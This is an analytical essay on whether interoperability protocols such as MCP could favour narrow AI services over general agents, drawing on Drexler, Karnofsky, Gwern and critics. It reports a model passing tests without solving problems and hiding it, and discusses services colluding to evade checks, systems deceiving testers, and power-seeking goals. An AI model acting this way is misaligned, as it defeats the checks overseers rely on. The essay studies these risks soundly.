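# Could interoperability standards for AI tools steer the field away from general agents?

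## What the question means: services, agents and protocols

Interoperability standards are technical rules that let products from different makers work together. They let any web browser open any website, for example, and since late 2024 AI companies have adopted similar standards for connecting AI systems to outside tools, to data and to each other. General agents are AI systems that pursue open-ended goals across many domains. Some people who worry about highly autonomous AI think that if a common standard made it easy to combine many small, specialised AI services, the combination might be useful enough that companies would build fewer general agents. Sceptics answer that the same standard would also make general agents more useful, or that enough combined services would amount to a general agent.

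A firm that needs to check and renew a contract with a German supplier could use AI in at least two ways. In the first, an employee sends the document to a translation service, passes the English text to a clause checker that flags unusual terms, decides what to do about the flags, and asks a scheduling service to book the signing. In the second, the employee tells a general agent to check the contract and renew it if the terms look fine. The agent finds the file, translates it, compares it with last year's version, writes to the supplier about a price change, and books the signing. Both may produce the same signed contract, but in the first a person chooses every step, and no single system handles more than a small part of the firm's business.

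### Services, agents and orchestrators

A narrow service is an AI system that does one bounded kind of task on request and returns a result. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong emphasize that a service delivers bounded results, with bounded resources, in bounded time. They take the idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that general AI capability could take the form of a large collection of services, with no single all-purpose agent at the centre.

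Translation is Drexler's standard example, and it shows that a narrow task can require broad knowledge. The task ends once the system has produced the translated text, but translating contracts really well requires knowing some law, some commerce and a fair amount about the world. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) instead reserves "narrow AI" for systems that developers train for one task or a small family of tasks, and that need retraining for anything else. A clause checker that a start-up builds on top of a general language model does not meet Aguirre's definition but can still meet Drexler's. The choice of definition therefore affects any measurement of whether the industry is becoming narrower.

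A general agent chooses its own steps and tools as it works towards a goal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of products on sale at the end of 2025, included a product only if it did most of a task independently, made at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, had write access to a computer, and adapted to new tasks. It excluded products that handle only coding or only legal analysis. These criteria are fairly undemanding, and the agent in the contract example easily meets them.

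Tool AI is AI that informs or assists people, with limited autonomy and often limited scope. LessWrong contributors credit the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The forum post *Tools versus agents* reproduces Karnofsky's distinction. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool reports that action to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which plots a route but doesn't drive the car. Aguirre's definition of "Tool AI" is wider and can include quite general systems, and combinations of systems, as long as people have guaranteed control over them.

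Composition means joining several services to do a task that none does alone. An orchestrator has to decide which service to call, when, and with what input. In the first contract design, the employee does this. The orchestrator could also be a short program that always calls the translator, then the checker, then the scheduler, or a language model that reads the request and works out the sequence. Drexler allowed for this, writing that some of the specialised providers in a complex service "provide the service of aggregating and coordinating other service providers". The joined system has only the freedom its designers gave it when the orchestrator is a person or a fixed program, but if a capable general model takes that role, the first design starts to look a lot like the second.

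### Scope and autonomy are separate dimensions

Narrow services and general agents differ in both autonomy and generality, but a system can also be high in one and low in the other. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats the two as distinct properties and grades each from 0 to 5. At autonomy level 0, a system can act only as its user dictates, and at level 5 it performs every task without oversight. At generality level 1, a system masters a single task, such as one game, and at level 5 it can do the full range of human cognitive work. The paper's ratings fill three of the four cells below. The remaining cell holds Drexler's translation service and AlphaFold, a protein structure prediction program that Aguirre lists as narrow AI.

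| | Tool: a person acts on the output | Agent: the system acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A translation service; AlphaFold | A Waymo self-driving car (autonomy 4, generality 2) |
| **General** | ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot (autonomy 2, generality 3) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools (autonomy 3, generality 3) |

The Waymo car is the most autonomous system that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate, but it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 could do a much wider range of tasks but could affect the world only through the people who read its answers. A policy aimed at autonomy would therefore cover different products from one aimed at generality. A standard that favoured narrow services might lead to many narrow agents, which some supporters of tool AI would not count as a success.

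The two dimensions are also less independent in practice than in theory. Aguirre adds a third, intelligence, and sees the main danger in systems that are high in all three. Aguirre warns that pushing hard on any one dimension tends to raise the others. In particular, it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same underlying model can have a hugely different profile depending on the tools and surroundings developers give it. Some of the difference between the two lower cells therefore comes from what developers connect to the model.

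### What a protocol does

A protocol is a shared set of rules for the format and order of messages between systems. The most widely used protocol for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) explains that before MCP, each pairing of an agent with a tool might have needed its own way of interacting. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) calls this an M×N problem and gives it as the reason for creating MCP.

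Suppose there are 20 AI applications and 500 tools, and every application should be able to use every tool. Without a shared protocol, developers must write 20 × 500 = 10,000 separate connectors and repair them whenever either side changes. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs one adapter, for a total of 20 + 500 = 520. The developer of a 501st tool then has to write one adapter instead of 20 connectors.

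With only one application, a protocol saves no work, because the 500 services need 500 connectors without it and 501 adapters with it. An open protocol reduces work only where there are many applications and many services, so a market with a single dominant assistant would gain little from it in this way. If the 500 services instead call each other directly, there are 500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750 possible pairs, and 500 adapters cover them all. Nobody would want all those pairs, but the small number of adapters partly explains the appeal of composition. A small company with an excellent clause checker could offer it to everyone else's systems by building one adapter.

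The formula, however, applies whether the protocol connects narrow services or general agents. If the 20 applications are general agents, each of them gains 500 tools. Anthropic promotes the protocol as a way for an AI assistant to reach thousands of applications without custom work. Rafael Granados writes in *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses MCP, that a model without tools lists the steps and "you become its hands". Once the tools are connected, the model can take the steps itself, which moves a general system from the tool column to the agent column in the grid above.

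An adapter also can't ensure that two tools mean the same thing by a term. For example, the clause checker might return a "renewal date", meaning the last day to give notice, and the scheduler might read it as the day the contract ends. The firm would then miss its deadline even though the message was correctly formatted. A column in Communications of the ACM raised the question of whether AI systems in general might need shared standards for meaning as well as syntax, because natural language is so ambiguous. A person or a capable model acting as orchestrator can often catch such a mismatch, but a fixed program usually can't, which gives builders a practical reason to use a general model in that role.

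### Which kind of standard

An interoperability standard specifies how products should exchange messages. A safety standard specifies what a product must or must not do, or how a company should manage its risks. For the contract, an interoperability standard would fix the format in which the clause checker receives the document, while a safety standard might require a person to approve the signature. Staufer and colleagues separate the two in their survey. They record MCP among the ways agents interact with other systems, and list ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, among the assurance standards that companies adopt to reassure customers. One document can do both jobs, because a message format can include a compulsory field for human approval.

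Standards also differ in why companies follow them. A de facto standard prevails through adoption, without a legal or official mandate. Bucknall and colleagues classify MCP as a de facto standard and attribute the success of such protocols to soft power and network effects, in which a protocol becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A mandated standard is required by a government or another authority. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that carries web pages, spread through a mix of voluntary adoption and mandate. All the technical pieces existed by the late 1990s, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still defaulted to the unencrypted version. Bucknall and colleagues credit the eventual switch to cheaper and simpler security certificates, browser warnings about insecure sites, and a US government order that all federal websites support HTTPS by the end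 of 2016.

A mandate can steer the field by forbidding things, while a de facto standard can only make some options cheaper or more useful than others, and companies that dislike its terms can ignore it or write their own. The hope that standards will favor narrow services rests mostly on de facto standards, so they would have to make narrow services attractive enough for companies to choose them.

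### What it would mean to steer

"Steering the field" is vague enough that almost any outcome could count as success. Researchers could, at least in principle, observe where investors and companies put their money, which models developers train, and which products they sell.

Narrow products can run on general models. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on just three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and a start-up with a narrow clause checker can rent the same models. A protocol might thus fill the market with narrow products while the money for training kept going to a few very general models. That might satisfy someone who worries about general agents acting in the world, but it would not help someone who worries about the models themselves, and it might make their problem worse, because every narrow product would add to the revenue of the companies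 that train those models.

The question also covers effects of very different sizes. The weak claim is that a standard gives narrow services a larger share of money, training or sales than they would have had without it. The strong claim is that a standard stops companies from building general agents at all. For example, an industry might spend $100 billion a year on AI products, $60 billion of it on general agents, and later spend $200 billion a year. If a protocol held the agents' share to 50% when it would otherwise have reached 70%, the weak claim would be true, but spending on general agents would still have grown from $60 billion to $100 billion.

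The example also shows why the weak claim is hard to test. The 70% is a guess about a world without the protocol, which nobody can observe. A rise in the number of narrow services proves little when everything else is rising too. The survey by Staufer and colleagues can't provide the ratio either, because it deliberately excluded specialised agents.

Aguirre wants something close to the strong outcome but does not expect a protocol to bring it about. *Keep the Future Human* describes combining AI components into larger systems under human oversight, and predicts that companies would redirect resources towards smaller and more specialised systems. But companies would turn to these approaches in response to legal caps on computing power and strict liability for systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable.

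### Where things stand in December 2026

Companies already sell general agents widely. Of the 30 in the survey, 24 came out or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Staufer and colleagues also cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents.

The protocols have spread along with them. Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP. Six, all of them business platforms, support Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents delegate tasks to each other. Bucknall and colleagues report more than 170,000 tools for MCP. They note that MCP reached over 70,000 servers, the small programs that offer those tools, about 15 months after its launch; the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry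 body under the Linux Foundation. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organisations, less than a year after its launch.

So a standard that favoured narrow services would enter a market that already has a leading protocol and many general agents using it. The question is whether anyone could change the industry's course, which is harder than setting it at the start.

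The argument over tools and agents is older than any of these protocols. The forum post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* recounts that in 2012 Karnofsky said tools ought to be "our default picture" of how general AI would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, replied that this was far from obvious. The essayist Gwern went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that autonomous systems would beat tools on intelligence, efficiency and economic value. Drexler developed the fullest model for the hopeful side, and the case for a shared protocol builds on it. Others doubt that the choice is real, because enough narrow systems under a capable orchestrator may become a general agent. Evidence can settle parts of this dispute: how well joined services perform against a single agent, whether today's protocols help services or agents more, why some standards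 spread while others fail, and what the people who write standards want. The hardest part may be finding a case where a standard kept an industry from building something it wanted to.

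## The case for: narrow services joined by a shared protocol

The hope for a protocol that favours narrow services rests on an older claim that a collection of such services could do whatever people want from a general agent. Drexler made that claim in 2019, and in 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published a scenario in which AI develops mainly as tools. Both explain why a world of services or tools would be attractive, but supporters still have to supply most of the argument that a protocol could steer the industry towards it.

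### General capability without a general agent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across nearly all cognitive work. Many writers assume that AGI would be a single agent that learns, plans and improves itself in pursuit of goals in the world. Drexler's alternative is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which different services do tasks such as translating, proving theorems and driving cars, and none needs the skills of all the others.

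A fixed collection of services couldn't handle tasks that nobody had foreseen, so CAIS includes services that develop new ones. When a user makes a request, some systems work out what the user wants, and others design, train, test and upgrade a product that does it. AI was already automating parts of this work in 2019, such as the search for better network designs. If it eventually automates the rest, the collection can grow to cover any task. Drexler therefore treats "comprehensive" in CAIS as equivalent to "general" in AGI.

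Many services can be mathematical functions, which take an input and return an output. Drexler's examples include a function f from an action and a present state to a predicted outcome, and a function g from an outcome to predicted human approval. Together, g(f(a, s)) estimates how much people would approve of taking action a in state s, and a self-driving car can use that score to choose how to steer towards the passenger's destination. Neither function has a goal or stores anything from the last trip, however much intelligence went into making it. A protocol could specify the types of input and output, so that one company's g would accept the outcomes another company's f predicts.

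Drexler also expected composed systems to perform better. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system that learns only from driving may handle this badly. But children often chase balls in playgrounds, and a separate model of human behaviour could learn the pattern there and supply it to the car. A system for theoretical physics could likewise use a specialised mathematics system.

A system of narrow services still has to match each request to the right service. Drexler proposed to "tile" the space of tasks with services. Software would represent tasks and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, so that similar tasks lie close together. The system would then send a request to the services closest to it, so a request to translate a Portuguese patent would go to the translation and patent-law services. If enough services cover the space, they look to the user like one general system.

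People have given two reasons to think someone will build AGI agents anyway. The first is that self-improving AI will become such an agent. Drexler answers that AI can speed up AI research without any system modifying itself. The second is that agents would be too valuable to resist. But armies and companies want particular things done, and they care about quality, cost and effort. If services can deliver all of this, a self-modifying agent adds little beyond satisfying curiosity and an old ambition.

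Drexler meant the model as both a description and a recommendation. AI products in 2019 mostly performed bounded tasks, and he thought developers should deliberately keep building them that way. It helps that the recommendation matched existing practice, because companies adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what the industry is already doing. This is also much of the appeal of a protocol, which would be convenient for companies and require no sacrifice from them.

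### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years later, objects that the report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. After reading the report, the post's author had pictured a separate model, trained from scratch, for every task in the economy.

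Drexler has conceded much of this. After GPT-4's release, Drexler reviewed the model and acknowledged having expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. The 2019 report had also argued that putting every ability into one agent would be needlessly complex. Language models weakened that argument significantly, though in Drexler's view not decisively. General agents now looked easier to build, and Drexler thought people would probably build them.

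However, Drexler kept the core of the model. Developers still adapt general models to focused roles, because this makes them cheaper, better at the task and more reliable. He knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents.

By 2025 the scheme included a role for general models. In Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), large models specialise in interpreting requests, keeping track of context and delegating, while smaller models supply depth in particular fields. The case for this division of labour rests partly on training costs. The cost of training a language model is roughly proportional to N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. Developers who spend efficiently increase D in proportion to N, so the cost grows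 with N². A model with 50 billion parameters therefore costs about (50/500)² = 1/100 as much to train as one with 500 billion. The budget for one 500-billion-parameter model could instead pay for 100 models of 50 billion parameters, with 10 times as many parameters in total, or for 10,000 models of 5 billion, with 100 times as many.

This comparison somewhat overstates the specialists' advantage. The 10,000 small models would each train on a hundredth as much text as the large one, or 100 times as much in total, and each would have to learn grammar and common sense from scratch. Drexler limits the claim to computing costs, however, and accepts that other costs have kept the results modest so far.

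### Designing a drug with separate services

Biomedical research already has systems of roughly this kind. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes Biomni, in which Stanford researchers used a language model to direct 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay by Drexler, gives people a larger role than Biomni does. In it, several AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose among the plans with AI advice, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and other systems assess the results so that people can revise the plan.

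Suppose a company wants a drug for a lung disease and works in this way. The numbers are invented.

1. A literature service lists ten proteins that may drive the disease, with the evidence for each. The company's biologists choose one.
2. A service such as AlphaFold predicts the protein's shape. Three design services from different makers then propose 1,000 molecules each.
3. One service predicts how tightly each of the 3,000 molecules binds to the protein, and two others predict whether it is toxic. The company's chemists read the scores, look into the disagreements and pick 20 molecules.
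4. A synthesis service works out how to make them. A laboratory makes them and tests them on cells, and an analysis service compares the results with the predictions.
5. The team takes one molecule forward to animal tests, goes back to the design services with what it has learned, or drops the project. Trials in people would need a regulator's permission, as for any drug.

A design service in this project only returns a list of molecules. It can't order chemicals or decide whether the project should continue. A general agent told to find a drug for the disease might make all these decisions itself, and the biologists might not learn which protein it had chosen until they read its final report.

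The protocol would specify how services describe a molecule, a score and a margin of error. The company could then try a fourth design service without writing new software for it. The protocol would also have to specify the units, since reading micromolar as nanomolar would make a weak molecule look a thousand times stronger than it is.

Separate parts are also easier to check. Before paying for a toxicity service, the company can run it on 500 compounds whose toxicity it already knows, and it can switch if a rival does better on the same compounds. Testing the same skill inside a general agent is harder. Drexler points out that a component's results become ambiguous once it is part of a system with its own goals, because such a system may have an incentive to deceive the tester.

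Using two toxicity services helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 molecules are toxic and each service misses 10% of them. If the errors are independent, both services miss a given toxic molecule only 1% of the time, so 3 toxic molecules get past both, compared with 30 for one service alone. But if both makers rent the same model, their errors will overlap, and the number that get past both could be close to 30. Drexler states that independent checks require diversity among AI systems. A market in which nearly all the leading agents run on three families of models may not have enough diversity.

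Drug development is a favourable example. The human decisions might add a few weeks to a project that already takes years because laboratory tests and trials are slow. But a defender facing an automated attack on a computer network could lose the network while waiting for a person to decide.

### Which risks the structure would reduce

The main worry about general agents is that they might seek power as a means to some other end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an agent with any of a wide range of final goals would find it useful to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more intelligent. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a system that aims to play the best possible game of chess and could turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery to do so.

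Drexler accepts the argument for goals of indefinite scope and duration but denies that useful work requires such goals. Google's translation system aims only to translate the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent would not give it a broader aim. A service that must design 1,000 molecules for the company by Tuesday gains nothing from controlling a laboratory next year. Developers can also train such systems to avoid off-task planning, since it wastes computing power.

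Another danger is that an agent might change in ways its makers don't notice. In the CAIS model, the systems that develop products are separate from the products. So the toxicity service that the company tested in March is still the same program in June unless someone has released a new version, which the company can then test.

Services might also collude, for example if a toxicity checker approved bad molecules to help a design service. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that collusion needs a shared improper goal, and that a sensible architecture gives its parts opposing roles, diverse training and few ways to communicate. A checker that keeps no memory between calls and gains nothing from a molecule's success has little ability or reason to collude. The aim is to make the whole system trustworthy even when some of its services aren't.

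Drexler lists many risks that would remain. Services for designing medicines could help someone design a poison. Companies could use excellent AI to make products more addictive. Someone could use the service that develops other services to build the kind of agent the model was supposed to make unnecessary, and services might interact in ways nobody intended. In the later review, Drexler expected people who use AI harmfully or irresponsibly to be the dominant threat. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are safe either. *Keep The Future Human* compares the tool to a chainsaw, which is unsafe but has no plans of its own, and the alternative to a pet tiger.

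### From a safer design to a steering protocol

None of this gives companies a reason to change course. In August 2025, the Foresight Institute launched two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers for how AI might develop differently. In the Tool AI pathway, they imagine powerful, controllable systems with limited agency and explore whether these could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. They drew on interviews with Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, but don't claim their endorsement.

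Neither the launch announcement nor the summary on the project's website, *AI Pathways*, gives shared standards any role. The description of Foresight Institute's podcast episode *Tools or Agents?* (2025) lists incentives, liability and design choices as the ways to steer toward Tool AI. Aguirre, the guest on that episode, later called for liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. Most of these measures depend on a government or a court. The protocol argument instead relies on convenience to achieve some of what law would otherwise have to.

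It needs roughly six premises:

1. Narrow services can cover most of the valuable tasks.
2. The cost of joining services is the main thing holding composition back.
3. A shared protocol removes most of that cost.
4. Buyers then prefer systems whose parts they can check and replace.
5. Investment follows the buyers, and less of it goes to general agents.
6. Early adoption makes the pattern last.

The full argument requires all six premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be only about 26% (0.8⁶). But even partial success, such as a protocol that removed a third of the integration cost and persuaded some buyers to switch, could raise narrow services' share of the market.

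Drexler holds the premise about coverage in a stronger form than the argument needs. Foresight's version is more cautious, promising many of the benefits of AGI. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) is more cautious still. It models a "Tool World" as a restriction on AI development, in which narrow systems raise human productivity but never add up to general intelligence. The difference matters for steering because nobody has much reason to abandon services that can do everything an agent can, but if a world of tools gives up a lot of economic growth, every company and country in it has a lasting incentive to build agents.

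Drexler agrees with about half of what the argument requires about integration. *Orchestrating Intelligence* attributes the limited results of specialisation to two obstacles: the difficulty of coordinating specialists and the difficulty of making good ones at all. Coordination means choosing the right specialist, carrying context from one system to the next and managing the workflow. Making a good specialist is hard because cardiologists, for example, know which data a cardiology model needs and when its answers are wrong, but rarely know how to train one, while AI companies have the opposite problem. A shared protocol can help with coordination, but it does little to help a hospital build its model.

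A shared protocol also leaves part of the coordination problem unsolved. It saves companies from writing thousands of connectors, but connectors aren't on Drexler's list of coordination problems. Drexler expects those problems to shrink mainly because AI systems are learning to orchestrate other AI systems, and mentions standardised protocols only in passing, as something large companies already use for this. Supporters can answer that choosing among specialist services would become much easier, even for a simple program or a busy chemist, if a richer protocol required every service to publish its accuracy, price and known limits in a common format.

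Drexler gives reasons for his prediction about buyers but no market evidence. Buyers can test parts separately, reuse the good ones and make suppliers compete. Developers can update one specialist without retraining everything else, and a small organisation with rare expertise can sell a single excellent part. These advantages probably matter most to buyers who have to justify their decisions, such as hospitals, banks and drug companies, and may matter less to someone who just wants to book a holiday.

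This case only implies that investment would then move away from general agents, and Drexler partly disagrees. In the 2019 report, he found the practical incentives for AGI agents surprisingly weak, but still thought AGI was likely to arrive "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to realise the dream. A laboratory set on building AGI might carry on even if most of its customers preferred services. But its supporters would have to fund the work from a smaller market, so the change in demand could slow the laboratory without stopping it.

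Drexler and Aguirre also disagree about restricting computing power. Aguirre wants caps, but *Orchestrating Intelligence* predicts that such restrictions will become less effective as training gets cheaper and orchestrated small models achieve more, and it calls safety through constraints on development "less promising". A protocol that made composition very successful might therefore weaken one of the legal tools that other supporters of narrow AI rely on.

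The premise about lasting effects depends on lock-in, which Drexler and Foresight don't invoke. The people behind the Tool AI pathway may not need much lock-in. According to a passage that a reader quoted under the Foresight Institute's announcement, nearly all the experts interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. A member of the project replied that most seemed to see it as an interim solution that would leave open the option of developing AGI later, once society was better prepared. For them, a protocol could succeed by shifting the market towards services for ten years, even if general agents became dominant afterwards.

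## The case against: general agents win whatever the protocol

Critics of Drexler's model doubt that narrow services would win even if connecting them took no effort. Some expect human supervision to be too slow. Others expect agents to be more capable, or expect someone to build agents out of the services. The protocol itself might also favor general agents, because cheap, interchangeable tools could make general agents better value.

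### People in the loop are slow

Gwern argues that customers want results. They look up a route to get somewhere, and they take stock tips to make money. A tool only gives advice, so a person has to spend time acting on it.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much partial automation can speed up a job. If automation makes a share p of a job s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s gets, that can't exceed 1 / (1 − p). So if human review takes half the time, automating everything else perfectly at most doubles the speed. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, where algorithms compete over tiny fractions of a second. A firm whose staff cause half the delay can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, and its rivals will beat it.

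Review also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI improves. Suppose a contract takes nine hours of work and one hour of review. Skipping the review saves 10% of the time. If AI cuts the nine hours to six minutes, the job takes 66 minutes, and skipping the review saves 91%.

Human checks can also stop being useful. In advanced chess, where each player is a person with a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games. Software development has since moved in a similar direction. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) describes how a coding agent has a model write code, runs it to see whether it works, and tries again if it doesn't, without involving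 the user.

Drexler accepts that competition will push companies and armies to automate tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. But he argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, and that an AI that could make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options to a person. Leaders can also decide slowly in advance and still let their systems respond fast. The United States, for example, has spent decades planning and revising a nuclear strategy that allows for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler also thinks oversight adds value in design work, because finding out what people want is part of the job.

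Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on Drexler's report, found this less reassuring. He argued that if an AI adviser does almost all the thinking and a person approves the result, the AI is in effect the chief executive and the person is a board of directors with the power to stop it.

Drexler is probably right that senior people will keep the largest decisions, since few of them will want to give up their own authority. But this gives companies little reason to use narrow services, because a chief executive can keep control of strategy and hand everything below it to general agents.

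The speed argument also falls short, because speed gives companies a reason to remove people, which favours autonomy but not necessarily generality. Trading algorithms, for example, run without people but are very narrow. A fixed program could likewise pass a contract from the translator to the clause checker to the scheduler without a person in between. The pressure towards generality comes mostly from cases the program's author didn't foresee, where a person or an agent has to work out what to do next.

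### Agents may also think better

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to gather, how long to compute and which outside software to consult will learn more from the same resources than one that can't make those choices.

For example, suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses, and each test shows only whether one dose is toxic. If the researchers fix all their tests in advance, they need 999 to be sure of the answer. If they choose each dose after seeing the last result, they can start in the middle, discard half the remaining range each time, and finish in 10 tests.

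The saving is unusually large here, but Gwern cites similar results from statistics. Trials that can stop early often need only a fraction of a fixed trial's sample, and adaptive designs can gain 50% or more over naive ones. Neural networks also benefit when they can focus on the relevant parts of an input or choose their own training examples.

Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, and so work as a tool. It therefore equals the best tool where action is useless and does better where action helps, as long as it has enough data to learn when not to act.

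The proof covers performance but not assurance. A clause checker with no access to the company's signature can't sign a bad contract, whereas the company has to trust an agent with access not to sign one, even if its advice is exactly the same.

Drexler responds to the broader argument by saying that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, can also produce bounded services. For example, a program that finds the toxic dose chooses its own data but still stops after ten tests. Many of Gwern's examples are like this, and they don't show that a capable system needs open-ended goals. The argument is stronger for the orchestrator, because a system with some freedom to act is better at choosing among hundreds of services, noticing an odd result and trying something else.

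Specialised agents may also struggle to stay ahead. Benn Stancil argues in *Your agent will be your undoing* (2026) that they might work at first but don't last. He expects a powerful model to catch up eventually, running in a general-purpose harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) that its developers designed alongside it. If he is right, specialists will have to compete on price or on how easy they are to check. This is a forecast, though, and measured comparisons with composed systems are better evidence.

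Developers might not even be able to keep a very capable system from becoming an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that AI systems behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. Its examples include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes returned the expected test results without solving the problem and, according to users, hid this in the code. This counts against Drexler's expectation that optimisation keeps systems on task. But the model was cheating at its assigned task, not pursuing a project of its own. It is harder to dispute the supplement's commercial point that AI companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

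### Someone will put the pieces together

In the discussion of Drexler's report, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked why someone wouldn't combine services into an AGI agent as soon as they could. Drexler had conceded that this was possible, but thought that people would have little reason to do it and could use the services to prepare defences first. Dai saw no reason to expect that there would be time to prepare. If an agent might let someone take over before the defences were ready, they would have a motive to build it quickly.

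Dai's recipe for a general agent was to connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and to connect both to the internet so that they can call other services. Rohin Shah, who had written a summary of the report, replied that each part would still be bounded. The planner could think for an hour and stop, and people could read its plan before it was carried out. Dai answered that someone in a hurry would remove the human-readable step and have the planner write directly for the second service. Shah agreed that bounded parts don't guarantee a safe plan, but still thought that a danger in a visible plan would be easier to deal with than one inside a single opaque agent.

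Companies now build general agents roughly by combining a language model that makes the plan, ordinary software that carries out the steps, and outside tools that supply the rest. Drexler argued that AGI agents would be needlessly complex, but a shared protocol makes it easier to assemble general agents this way.

If the aim is to raise narrow services' share of the market, it hardly matters that a few people build general agents while most companies buy services. But those few people might be enough to cause a catastrophe if it takes only one badly designed agent.

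Ngo argued that more powerful services are easier to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent, but are harder to make safe individually. Combining services for an unfamiliar task probably requires a broad understanding of the world, so the service that combines them might need the abilities people hoped to avoid.

Soares put a stronger version of this argument to Drexler. He argued that dividing a system into services either loses what is essential to intelligence, so the parts can't do the work that matters, or leaves one part so general that it brings back the whole problem of controlling a general agent. For instance, a drug-design service that only varies known molecules may never find a new kind of treatment. A service that can do original biology, plan its own experiments and revise its theories might find one, but it's hard to call that service narrow.

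The dilemma is less damaging if the parts don't have to be weak. Drexler's model allows very intelligent components and relies on the claim that collusion among them is fragile and easy to disrupt. Soares also asked whether services could do something drastic enough to end the danger from AI, which is more than a market needs. Translation and protein prediction are valuable without that, and a protocol could increase their sales.

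Even critics who would prefer services to general agents disagree about whether to help services compete. Ngo at first thought it was worth looking for ways to make modular, bounded AI more competitive, which is roughly what a protocol would do. Dai objected that services that reduce risk often need broad judgement, while many services that increase risk need only technical skill and would probably arrive earlier. Ngo called this a good point and replaced the original conclusion with a more measured one.

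### Cheap tools make agents more valuable

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. General agents and the tools they call are complements, so a protocol that makes tools cheap and interchangeable should increase demand for general agents.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 firms are each considering buying one contract review, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $10. At a total price of P dollars, 1,000 − 100P firms buy. Each review needs one use of a general agent and one set of tools, which costs t dollars. The agent company has no competitors and negligible running costs, so it earns the most by charging (10 − t)/2 dollars per use. A protocol then makes the toolmakers compete, and t falls from $4 to $1.

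| | Before the protocol | After the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the tools | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Agent company's fee | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| Total price of a review | $7.00 | $5.50 |
| Reviews sold | 300 | 450 |
| Agent company's revenue | $900 | $2,025 |
| Toolmakers' revenue | $1,200 | $450 |

Buyers pay less and get more reviews, but the agent company keeps half of the $3 saved on each review and more than doubles its revenue without owning any tools. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) draws the same lesson from open-source software. A firm that controls a bottleneck, such as distribution or the customer relationship, benefits when everything used alongside it becomes a commodity. Microsoft, for example, was once hostile to the free operating system Linux but came to support it on its own cloud platform.

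The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz applies this argument to MCP in *Competitive Strategy in AI* (2026). Google gave away maps, email and a browser to bring people to its search engine, and Tunguz lists MCP among the complements that Anthropic gives away to increase use of its model. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic's announcement, presents the protocol as a replacement for fragmented integrations. The two accounts can both be true, since Tunguz infers the strategy from Anthropic's products and the economic effect is the same whatever the company intended.

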